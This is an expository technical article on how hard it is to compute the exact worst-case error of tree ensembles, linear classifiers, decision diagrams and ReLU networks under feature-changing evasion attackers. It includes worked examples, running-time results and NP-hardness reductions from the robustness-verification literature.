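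The number of instances this spares depends on the forest. Calzavara and colleagues divided the features into groups and trained each tree on one group. They let the attacker change two features of each instance in a breast cancer dataset. With five groups, two features can affect at most two fifths of the trees, and the quick count showed that 82% of the test instances were safe. With three groups, two features can affect two thirds of the trees, and the quick count could not show that any instance was safe.

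### Infinitely many attacks, finitely many predictions

If a feature can take any real value, A(x) is usually infinite, so its members can't all be checked one by one. A decision tree only compares features with thresholds, so two inputs that lie on the same side of every threshold get the same prediction. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into finitely many cells, and it is enough to check one reachable input, a representative, from each cell that A(x) overlaps.

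In the four-instance example, the only threshold is 5. The attacker can move the instance at 6 to either side of it, so that instance needs two checks, one for values up to 5 and one for values above 5. The attacker cannot move any of the other three instances across the threshold, so each needs one check. Five predictions therefore give the exact error rate under attack.

The same idea works for an ensemble if the evaluator pools the thresholds from all the trees. For an attacker who can set a limited number of features to any value, the feature-partitioning paper tries each of a feature's thresholds, plus infinity, as the new value. A value equal to a threshold passes the test "at most this threshold" and fails it for every lower threshold, so it can represent the whole interval just below that threshold. Infinity represents everything above the highest threshold.

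The number of cells can still be large. Suppose there are 30 features with 10 thresholds each, so each feature has 11 intervals, one of which already contains the instance. An attacker who can change up to two features can reach 1 + 30 · 10 + 435 · 100 = 43,801 cells, where 435 is the number of pairs of features. With 20 thresholds per feature, the number rises to 174,601. With 10 thresholds per feature but up to three changed features, it rises to about 4.1 million. Larger ensembles take more computation both because they tend to have more thresholds and because every check has to run through every tree.

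If an attacker can change all d features at once, as in the ‖·‖∞ ball, the number of attacks to check is again exponential in d. Even if only one threshold per feature is within reach, each feature can end up on either side of it, which makes 2^d cells. The method also requires thresholds, and a typical neural network does not split its inputs at thresholds, so its evaluator can't pick representatives this way.

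### Enumerating the rewriting-rule attacker

The rewriting-rule attacker needs more care, because a move that doesn't affect the prediction may still make another move possible. The algorithm that Calzavara and colleagues describe in *Treant* works recursively:

1. Find the rules whose preconditions the current input satisfies and whose cost the remaining budget covers.
2. For each of these rules, work out the interval of values that the changed feature could take.
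3. Cut the interval at every threshold that the ensemble uses for that feature, and at the ends of the preconditions of all rules that change it.
4. In each piece, apply the largest possible change, which produces one new input.
5. Repeat from step 1 for each new input, with the cost of the rule deducted from the budget.
6. When no affordable rule is left, return the inputs that crossed at least one of the ensemble's thresholds.

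In their example, the input is (7, 9) and the tree compares feature 2 with the threshold 12. The attacker has a budget of 2 and a rule that can add up to 3 to feature 2 when its value is between 6 and 10. Each application uses 1 unit of the budget. One application can bring the value anywhere from 9 to 12. The algorithm cuts this interval at 10, where the rule's precondition ends, and keeps 10 and 12 as representatives.

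Neither 10 nor 12 crosses the threshold, since the tree treats 12 as "at most 12". From 12 the attacker cannot continue, because the rule no longer applies. From 10 the attacker can use the rule again and reach any value up to 13. The algorithm cuts the interval from 10 to 13 at the threshold, 12, and the piece above 12 yields the input (7, 13), the only attack the algorithm returns. If it had cut the intervals only at the tree's threshold, it would have gone straight to 12 and missed this attack.

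### Measured running times

In their 2020 study on certifying decision trees, Calzavara and colleagues timed this enumeration on three datasets, with one decision tree for each. The Census data describe American citizens, and the tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker had four rules. Raising the capital gain by 200 or lowering the capital loss by 200 used 5 units of the attacker's budget, and adding an hour to the working week or a year to the person's age used 10. The researchers tested budgets of 20, 40, 60 and 80.

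Each step up in budget multiplied the running time on Census by about three. At a budget of 100, the enumeration took more than 12 hours. The test set was a tenth of 29,169 instances, so each instance took 15 seconds or more on average. The runs that finished gave the exact error rate under attack, which was 0.17 at a budget of 20 and 0.20 at a budget of 80, compared with a clean error rate of 0.14.

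Much of the increase comes from the number of rule combinations that fit within the budget. Ignoring preconditions and the order in which the attacker applies the rules, 30 combinations of the four Census rules fit within a budget of 20, and 1,485 fit within a budget of 80. Calzavara and colleagues call the growth in running time exponential. Measurements at four budgets are weak evidence for that, and the number of combinations of four fixed rules grows only like the fourth power of the budget. Either way, a running time that triples at each step soon becomes impractical.

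On the House data, where the tree predicts whether a house costs at least the median price, the enumeration was slow even at small budgets. The attacker again had four rules, each using 5 units of the budget per application, and budgets from 10 to 40. That allows only 15 combinations at the smallest budget and 495 at the largest, fewer than on Census. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the slowness to the tree's many different thresholds, which forced the enumeration to cut each interval into many pieces. On Wine, the third dataset, the time grew similarly with the budget but was lower because the dataset is smaller. On Census, the study's alternative, a program analysis, always finished in under an hour, though it gives an upper bound instead of the exact value.

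A year earlier, in the preprint of *Treant*, Calzavara and colleagues had found the same kind of enumeration computationally demanding but manageable, even for ensembles. Their rules were coarser. Their Census attacker could add up to $2,000 to the capital gain for a cost of 50, whereas the attacker in the 2020 study added $200 for a cost of 5. With a budget of 100 for capital gain, the first attacker can add $4,000 in two steps, while the second needs twenty. Smaller steps can describe an attacker's costs more precisely, but they also create many more sequences to enumerate.

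The problem can have a fast solution even when there are too many attacks to check one by one. For a single decision tree, for example, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) cites an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

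## For which classifiers can the worst attack be found quickly?

When K is large, an instance has too many versions (2^K) to check one by one, but there may still be a faster way to find the worst one. Similarly, a stack of 50 exam papers has more than 10⁶⁴ possible orders, but a person can sort it by mark in a few minutes because sorting doesn't require checking every order.

Whether the worst attack can be found quickly depends on both the classifier and the attacker. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The same classifier can be easy to evaluate against one attacker and NP-hard to evaluate against another whose moves look similar. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so no algorithm solves it quickly in all cases unless P = NP, which most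 computer scientists doubt.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and predicts the positive class if this score is at least 0:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose the features are binary and the classifier correctly predicts the positive class for x. The attacker wants to push the score below 0 by flipping at most K features. Flipping feature i lowers the score by sᵢ, which is wᵢ if the feature is 1 in x and −wᵢ if it is 0. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that the best attack is to flip the K features with the largest positive sᵢ, or all the features with positive sᵢ if there are fewer than K.

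A flip changes only its own term of the score, so flipping a set of features lowers the score by the sum of their sᵢ. The attacker can turn any other set of at most K features into the recommended set, or one that ties with it, by dropping members with negative sᵢ, filling any free places with unused features that have positive sᵢ, and swapping members for unused features with larger sᵢ. None of these steps reduces the total, so no set lowers the score more than the recommended one.

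With weights (4, −3, 2, 1), bias −2 and the instance x = (1, 0, 1, 1), the score is 4 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 5.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Drop in score if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one flip, the attacker can lower the score to 1, and the prediction stays positive. With two, it can flip features 1 and 2 and lower the score to −2. The instance is therefore robust for K = 1 but not for K = 2. With 100 features and K = 5, enumeration would check 79 million versions, whereas this method only ranks 100 numbers. Barceló and colleagues show that the method runs in time proportional to the size of the classifier.

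The method finds the lowest score the attacker can reach, so it also gives the exact worst case for graded losses that rise as the score falls. It works for other attackers with small changes. If the attacker can only add features, the evaluator ignores those that are already 1. If the features are real-valued and the attacker can move each by up to ε, the worst attack moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 10 in the example, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.5.

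For a linear classifier, the exact worst case can be easier to compute than the exact average. Suppose the attacker has a fixed list of K features. The worst attack flips every feature on the list that has a positive sᵢ. Suppose instead that random noise flips each feature on the list with probability 1/2. The chance of an error is then the fraction of the 2^K versions that the classifier gets wrong, and finding it exactly requires counting those versions. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete for linear classifiers, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The average can still be approximated efficiently.

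### When some flips cost more than others

The argument for linear classifiers assumed that every flip uses the same share of the budget, which is often unrealistic. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, points out that spam detection is one of the fields in which an adversary actively manipulates the data. A spammer loses more by deleting the product's name than by adding a harmless word.

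Suppose flipping feature i costs cᵢ and the attacker has a total budget of K. The attacker now wants the set of features with the largest total drop among those whose total cost is at most K. This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Two sets of costs for the same example show that ranking the features no longer works.

| Feature | Drop in score | Cost to attacker A (budget 6) | Cost to attacker B (budget 8) |
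|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If attacker A starts with the feature that lowers the score most, it flips feature 1 and then has only enough budget left for feature 4. The score ends at 0, which still counts as positive. Flipping features 2, 3 and 4 also costs 6 and lowers the score to −1. Attacker A would have succeeded by ranking features by drop in score per unit of cost. But if attacker B ranks them that way, it flips features 4 and 1, cannot use its remaining 2 units, and also stops at 0. Flipping features 1 and 3 costs 8 and lowers the score to −1.

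The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so is this attack problem. One proof starts from subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list of positive integers add up to exactly G. Given such a list, we can build a linear classifier with one feature per number. The number is both the feature's weight and the amount of the attacker's budget that flipping the feature uses. The bias is −G, the budget is G and all features of the instance are 0, so the score starts at −G. To raise it to 0, the attacker has to flip features whose numbers add up to at least G, but the budget allows at most G. So an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to G. This construction is a simpler version of one that *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) uses for decision trees.

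If the costs are small whole numbers, the problem is still manageable. Let M(i, q) be the largest drop the attacker can cause with the first i features and a budget of q. The attacker either leaves feature i alone or pays for it, so

M(i, q) = max { M(i − 1, q), M(i − 1, q − cᵢ) + sᵢ }

where the second option is available only if cᵢ ≤ q. Starting from M(0, q) = 0, the evaluator fills in a table with about d · K entries, and M(d, K) is the answer. With 100 features and a budget of 1,000, that is 100,000 entries. If someone specifies the costs to six more decimal places, the budget in the smallest unit becomes a billion and the table grows to 100 billion entries. Running times like this one, which are polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in how many digits they have, are called pseudo-polynomial.

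### A single decision tree

A decision tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, so an attacker succeeds by moving the input x to a leaf with the wrong label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each test on the path to the leaf sets an upper or lower limit on one feature. To move x into a box with the smallest change, each feature outside the box's limits has to move to the nearer limit, and the other features stay as they are. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute this change for each wrongly labelled leaf and take the smallest.

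Suppose the instance is (6, 8) with correct label −1. The tree first tests whether feature 1 is at most 5. If it is, the tree predicts +1 when feature 2 is at most 7, and −1 otherwise. If it isn't, the tree predicts −1 when feature 2 is at most 10.5, and +1 otherwise. Two leaves have the wrong label:

| Leaf that predicts +1 | Smallest change | Largest change to one feature | Euclidean length | Features changed |
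|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at most 5, feature 2 at most 7 | lower both by 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Feature 1 above 5, feature 2 above 10.5 | raise feature 2 by just over 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 1 can reach the first leaf but not the second. The reverse is true for an attacker who can change only one feature, but by any amount. In both cases the evaluator has to check only two leaves.

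Computing every box separately takes time proportional to n · d for a tree with n nodes and d features. Chen and colleagues reduce this to n for the ‖·‖∞ norm by updating the distance on the way down the tree, since each test changes the limits on only one feature. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) does the same for other norms.

The leaf-by-leaf method also suits simple versions of the rewriting-rule attacker, in which each rule's precondition concerns only the feature it changes. The features then affect each other only through the shared budget, so the smallest budget that reaches a box is the sum of the smallest amounts needed to bring each feature within the box's limits. If a wrong leaf requires 900 more capital gain and one more year of age, the Census attacker from the timing experiments needs 35 units: five steps of up to 200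 at 5 units each, and one year at 10. If each rule allows any amount up to its maximum, one pass over the tree per instance gives the exact answer, whereas the enumeration took more than 12 hours at a budget of 100.

### Decision diagrams

Barceló and colleagues describe a similar calculation for free binary decision diagrams. These resemble decision trees over binary features, except that several branches can lead to the same node. "Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice. Merging branches can make a diagram much smaller than the equivalent tree. A decision tree that computes whether 30 bits contain an odd number of 1s needs over a billion leaves, but a diagram needs only 59 test nodes, because at each bit it only matters whether the count so far is odd or even.

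For each node u, let r(u) be the smallest number of flips that lets the attacker get from u to a leaf with the wrong label. At a wrongly labelled leaf r(u) is 0, and at a correctly labelled leaf it is infinite. At any other node,

r(u) = min { r(u₀) + [x_u = 1], r(u₁) + [x_u = 0] }

where u₀ and u₁ are the next nodes when the tested feature is 0 or 1. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise, so the attacker pays one flip for taking the branch that x would not take.

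Consider a diagram that predicts "true" when at least two of three features are 1, and the instance (1, 1, 1), for which "true" is correct:

- The node for feature 3 matters only when exactly one of the first two features is 1. From there, one flip leads to "false", so r = 1.
- If feature 1 is 0, the node for feature 2 leads straight to "false" when feature 2 is 0. This takes one flip, so r = 1.
- If feature 1 is 1, flipping feature 2 leads to the node for feature 3, which needs another flip, so r = 2.
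- At the root, flipping feature 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and leaving it alone gives 0 + 2 = 2. So r = 2.

The instance is robust for K = 1 but not for K = 2. The calculation visits each node once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. The calculation requires a free diagram. If a path tested a feature twice, the recursion could treat the feature as 1 at the first test and 0 at the second, which is impossible for any real input.

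### Sums of one-split trees

Many classifiers add up the outputs of several trees. The simplest use stumps, trees with a single test. *Treant* and the other studies of evasion deal mostly with deeper trees, but stumps clearly show how the choice of attacker affects the difficulty of finding the worst attack.

Each stump tests one feature, so the evaluator can group the stumps by feature and write the total score as

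g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

where each g_j changes only at the thresholds for feature j. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute the exact error rate under a ‖·‖∞ attacker. Such an attacker can move each feature by up to ε regardless of what it does to the others, so the lowest total is the sum of the lowest values of the individual g_j. To find each of these, the evaluator tries one value from every interval between the thresholds within reach.

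With a Euclidean limit, the features have to share, so moving one feature further leaves less for the others. Each threshold now has a price and a benefit, as in the knapsack problem. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that the exact problem is NP-complete for every p-norm with p between 0 and infinity. (The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root, so the Euclidean norm has p = 2.)

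The worst attack is also easy to find when the attacker can change any K features by any amount. Each changed feature uses one unit of the budget, so the evaluator computes the biggest drop each feature can cause and adds up the K biggest, as for a linear classifier. Sums of stumps are therefore easy at both extremes, where the attacker is limited only in how many features it changes or only in how far it moves each one.

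Deeper trees lack this structure, because a tree's output can depend on several features at once and different trees can depend on the same feature. The exact problem is NP-hard for general tree ensembles. Chen and colleagues show that under a ‖·‖∞ attacker it can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. For example, three trees of 16 leaves each have at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, while for 100 such trees the maximum is about 10¹²⁰.

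### Keeping the thresholds apart

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues propose training ensembles that are easy to check. Ordinary ensembles are hard to check because attacks on different trees can interfere with each other. In the paper's example, the ensemble takes a vote of three trees, whose first tests compare feature 1 with 10, 12 and 17. The instance has the value 11 for this feature, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. The attacker can make the first tree wrong by lowering the value or the second wrong by raising it, but cannot do both at once. At least two trees are therefore always right, and the ensemble is robust. An evaluator who looked at each tree separately would find that two of them are not robust, and would miss that the ensemble is.

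They call an ensemble large-spread if, for every feature, any two thresholds in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's limit. The attacker can move a feature by up to k in either direction, a range of width 2k. That range can't contain thresholds from two different trees, so changing a given feature can affect at most one tree. The example fails the condition because the thresholds 10 and 12 are only 2 apart and need to be more than 4 apart, though 12 and 17 are far enough apart.

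In a large-spread ensemble, the cheapest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without any of them spoiling another. If an odd number m of trees vote, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it predict the wrong label. The change is 0 if the tree is already wrong.
2. Sort these changes by size and keep the smallest (m + 1)/2, which is just enough for a majority.
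3. Work out the size of the combined change. The instance is robust if this exceeds k.

Suppose there are five trees, and the three smallest attacks each change a single feature, by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If k = 1, a ‖·‖∞ attacker succeeds, because the largest change is 0.6. A Euclidean attacker also succeeds, because the combined length is about 0.78. An attacker whose changes can total at most 1 fails, because these total 1.3.

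If the ensemble has N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m, where the m log m term comes from sorting. This holds for every norm the paper covers. The condition is much stricter for an attacker limited by the number of features it changes. The difference between two thresholds then counts as at most 1, so it can never exceed 2k, and the condition holds only if no two trees share a feature.

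Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that in standard random forests on their data, every pair of trees violated the condition, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Picking a large-spread subset of a given size from a trained forest is itself NP-hard, so their training program uses a heuristic. It trains a forest with several times as many trees as it needs, starts from a random tree, and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features, pushing conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until no conflicts remain. If this takes too many rounds, it discards the tree and tries another. For larger ensembles, the developer can first divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each, since trees from different groups cannot conflict.

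Moving thresholds at random could easily make the trees less accurate. The table gives the results for 101 trees of depth up to 6, under a ‖·‖∞ attacker with the largest limit tested on each dataset. The first two datasets are images of clothes and handwritten digits, REWEMA is for malware detection, and Webspam for spam detection.

| Dataset | Limit k | Clean accuracy, standard forest | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, standard forest | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
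|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The ± marks cases where SILVA, the exact solver for standard forests, ran out of time on some instances. Most of the other settings, with smaller limits or fewer trees, lowered accuracy by at most 0.03. The two security datasets had the worst results. On REWEMA, a standard forest of only 25 shallow trees also reached 0.88, so the large-spread condition cancelled the whole benefit of a bigger forest. On Webspam, the condition lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 and raised robust accuracy by 0.01, a trade that is worthwhile only if an exact measurement matters a great deal.

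On the MNIST test set, the large-spread check took 129 seconds and settled every instance. SILVA, run on the standard forest with a timeout of 120 seconds per instance, took 22,220 seconds and left 168 instances undecided. An ensemble that is large-spread for the k chosen before training is also large-spread for every smaller k, but the evaluator can't rely on the fast check for an attacker with a larger k.

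### Boosted trees

Boosted ensembles, which are usually more accurate than voting forests, add up numerical scores from their trees. An attack on a tree then has both a size and an effect on the total, and either a small change with a small effect or a large change with a large effect may be better for the attacker. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues work out what the large-spread condition achieves in this case.

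Against a ‖·‖∞ attacker, the check is even simpler than for voting. Changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move the others, so the evaluator finds the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree and adds up the effects. This takes time proportional to N. For the other p-norms, the attacker must divide a single limit among the trees, so the problem is a knapsack in which the attacker picks at most one leaf from each tree. Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, using stumps that each test a different feature. Their exact method scales the distances to whole numbers, then fills in a table like the one for linear classifiers. To keep the table small, the evaluator can round the distances down and the limit up. This never misses a real attack, but it may report some robust instances as vulnerable.

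They also claim that the problem is NP-hard when the attacker can change only a limited number of features, but this looks doubtful. Their proof represents each number s in a subset-sum problem by a tree with s levels, so a 30-digit number would need an impossibly large tree. Their own table method also runs in polynomial time in this case, because the attacker never benefits from a budget larger than the number of features and the table never needs more columns than that.

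To train these ensembles, they modified LightGBM, a widely used program for boosting. Once a tree uses a threshold, later trees may not use any threshold for the same feature that would break the large-spread condition. Each new tree can correct the errors of earlier ones, including those the restriction caused. This probably explains why accuracy fell less than in the voting forests, where the thresholds moved only after training. Under ‖·‖∞ attackers the large-spread ensembles matched the accuracy of standard ones on all three datasets, and under the other attackers they lost at most 0.03.

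The large-spread ensembles' robust accuracy was usually at least as high as the standard ensembles' best possible value. But on Fashion-MNIST, when the changes could add up to at most 0.15, it was 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the standard ensemble. The time saved also varied. For ensembles of equal size and 500 test instances, the large-spread check took 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST at the largest ‖·‖∞ limit, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds. On MNIST, SILVA was just as fast at two of the limits and faster at the third.

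Ordinary training choices affect verification time too. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that random forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, whether or not they were trained for robustness. The models differed in depth and number of trees, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the training method. The paper states that nobody had designed a training method to keep verification time low, but this overlooks the large-spread work.

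Theorists have pursued the same goal for classifiers close to linear ones. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns a classifier along with a procedure for checking it, which rejects every point an attacker could flip within a Euclidean radius r. The guarantee assumes that randomness doesn't make algorithms fundamentally faster (P = BPP). For a fixed error tolerance ε, the checking time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows roughly like 1/ε². At a tolerance of 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100, which makes the check far too slow to run.

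The table below lists the cases, with d for the number of features, m for the number of trees, N for the total number of nodes and K for the attacker's budget.

| Classifier | Attacker | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | flips up to K features at equal cost | linear time |
| Linear | flips features at unequal costs | NP-hard; about d · K steps for whole-number costs |
| Single decision tree | any p-norm limit | time proportional to N |
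| Free binary decision diagram | flips up to K features | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | ‖·‖∞ limit, or up to K features | polynomial |
| Sum of stumps | p-norm limit, 0 < p < ∞ | NP-complete |
| Ensemble with a fixed number of trees or features | ‖·‖∞ limit | polynomial |
| Large-spread ensemble, majority vote | any p-norm limit | time proportional to N + m log m |
| Large-spread ensemble, boosted | ‖·‖∞ limit | time proportional to N |
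| Large-spread ensemble, boosted | p-norm limit, p = 1, 2, 3, … | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial |
| Tree ensemble without restrictions | any p-norm limit | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | flips up to K features | NP-complete |

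## Why is the exact value hard to compute for tree ensembles and neural networks?

Computing the exact value takes one pass for a single decision tree and a sort for a linear classifier, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for unrestricted tree ensembles or ReLU networks, and there is good reason to think none exists. A program that computed the exact value quickly for every such classifier would also solve many scheduling, packing and logic problems for which researchers have looked for a fast method and found none.

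### NP and reductions

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Take the formula

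(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Setting c to true makes both clauses true, which is easy to check. This formula has only 8 possible assignments, but one with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰. Although good programs skip most of them, no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

A reduction is a fast procedure that translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If 3-SAT reduces to a problem Q, then a fast algorithm for Q gives a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, because we can translate the formula into an instance of Q and run the algorithm on it. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. So a reduction from 3-SAT to Q proves that Q is NP-hard.

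Proving hardness requires translating formulas into classifiers, just as the argument about unequal flipping costs translated lists of numbers into linear classifiers. Translating classifiers into formulas would only show that a program for 3-SAT can evaluate classifiers.

### A formula turned into a tree ensemble

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives a short reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a binary feature and each clause becomes a small decision tree. The tree tests the clause's three variables in turn and outputs 1 as soon as one literal is true. Its only 0 leaf is the one reached when all three literals are false. (The paper describes trees with a single 1 leaf, but such a tree computes "and", while a clause is an "or" and needs a single 0 leaf.) The ensemble adds up the outputs and predicts 1 only if every tree outputs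 1.

For the example formula there are two trees:

| Input (a, b, c) | Tree for (a or b or c) | Tree for (not a or not b or c) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the test set contains only the instance (0, 0, 0), with the correct label 0, and the attacker can flip any features. The clean error rate is 0. The attacker can change the prediction to 1 by flipping c, so the error rate under attack is 1.

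The same translation works for any formula. If the ensemble predicts 1 for the all-zeros input, that input satisfies the formula and no further computation is needed. Otherwise the ensemble classifies the one test instance correctly, and the error rate under attack is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does. A formula with m clauses gives m trees of at most four leaves each, so the translation is quick, and an exact evaluator for tree ensembles could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT.

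The error rate is 0 if the clauses are the eight that can be made from three variables by negating any subset of them. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so exactly seven of the eight trees output 1 whatever the attacker does. The instance is therefore robust, but checking the trees one at a time would not show this, because the attacker can make any single tree output 1.

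The difficulty in this reduction comes from the trees sharing features, not from a limit on flips, since the attacker can flip as many features as it likes. For example, flipping a from (0, 0, 0) makes the first tree output 1, but flipping it from (0, 1, 0) makes the second tree output 0. If no two clauses shared a variable, the attacker could choose the flips for each tree separately. Large-spread ensembles are easy to check against a ‖·‖∞ attacker for much the same reason.

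The argument also works for ordinary forests, which take a majority vote instead of requiring all the trees to agree. If we add a third tree that always outputs 0 to the example, a majority for 1 still requires both of the original trees. With m clauses, m − 1 such trees are enough. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) reach a broader conclusion in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. They consider nine questions that someone might ask about a classifier, including how close a class comes to a given input. All nine have polynomial-time algorithms for single decision trees, but none does for random forests or boosted trees unless P = NP.

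### Flipping the inputs of a ReLU network

For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues start from the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k vertices is NP-complete. They make each vertex a binary feature, start with all features at 0, and build a network that outputs "true" exactly when the features flipped to 1 form a vertex cover. Flipping at most k features can therefore change the output exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

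Such a network exists because ReLU units can compute logic. On inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) is "not x", and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) is 1 only if all n inputs are 1. "Or" can be built from these two. For vertex cover, a smaller network will do. Give each edge between vertices u and v one hidden unit,

max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v)

which is 1 if neither end has been flipped and 0 otherwise. The score is 1/2 minus the sum of these units, and the network predicts the positive class if the score is at least 0.

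Consider a graph with a centre joined to three middle vertices, each also joined to its own outer vertex. It has seven vertices and six edges.

| Features flipped | Edges covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −5.5 |
| centre | 3 | −2.5 |
| centre and two middle vertices | 5 | −0.5 |
| all three middle vertices | 6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the attacker has three flips and ranks the features by their individual effect, which is the best method against a linear classifier. The attacker flips the centre first, which raises the score by 3, then flips two middle vertices, and fails. The successful attack does not flip the centre. The ranking fails because a ReLU unit stops responding once its edge is covered, so each middle vertex raises the score by 2 on its own but by only 1 after the centre has been flipped.

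### Real-valued inputs and a repaired proof

An attacker who alters a photograph can usually change each pixel by any amount up to a limit, so a proof about flips doesn't cover images. The best-known result for real-valued inputs comes from a 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues on the Reluplex solver. Given an interval for each input and each output of a ReLU network, they asked whether some input within the input intervals produces an output within the output intervals. They stated that this problem is NP-complete and gave a reduction from 3-SAT.

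Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agree with the statement but found a gap in each half of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as the evidence for a "yes". But an input made of real numbers might need an enormous number of digits, and the proof set no limit on that number.

Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off as the evidence. A unit that is on passes its total z through unchanged, so the evaluator replaces it with the equation "output = z" and the condition z ≥ 0. For a unit that is off, the evaluator writes "output = 0" and z ≤ 0. Every equation and condition is now linear, so linear programming can find a solution, or show that there isn't one, in polynomial time. A longer version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies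 the missing limit on the number of digits, so the input can serve as evidence after all.

The gap in the hardness half concerned inputs between 0 and 1. A logical variable is either true or false, but an attacker could set the corresponding feature to 0.3. Katz and colleagues had added a small piece of network to each input that was meant to rule this out. Sälzer and Lange show that every value from 0 to 1 passed its test. Their replacement computes

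max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

and requires the result to be 0. At x = 0.3 the result is −0.3, and only 0 and 1 pass. Katz and colleagues repaired this half in their own way in a 2021 version of their paper.

The on-and-off argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. A network with r ReLU units has 2^r patterns, so the evaluator can solve the problem with 2^r linear programs, or 1,024 for ten units. For any fixed number of units, the total time is polynomial. Restricting the network in other ways helps little. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number.

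Their problem lets the evaluator pick any intervals, which is more general than attacking a classifier. For attacks on a ReLU classifier, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the prediction changes anywhere within distance ε of an input under the p-norms, provided that inputs have a fixed number of digits, as digital images do. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves in its appendix that finding the largest value of a graded loss over a box of perturbations is also NP-hard.

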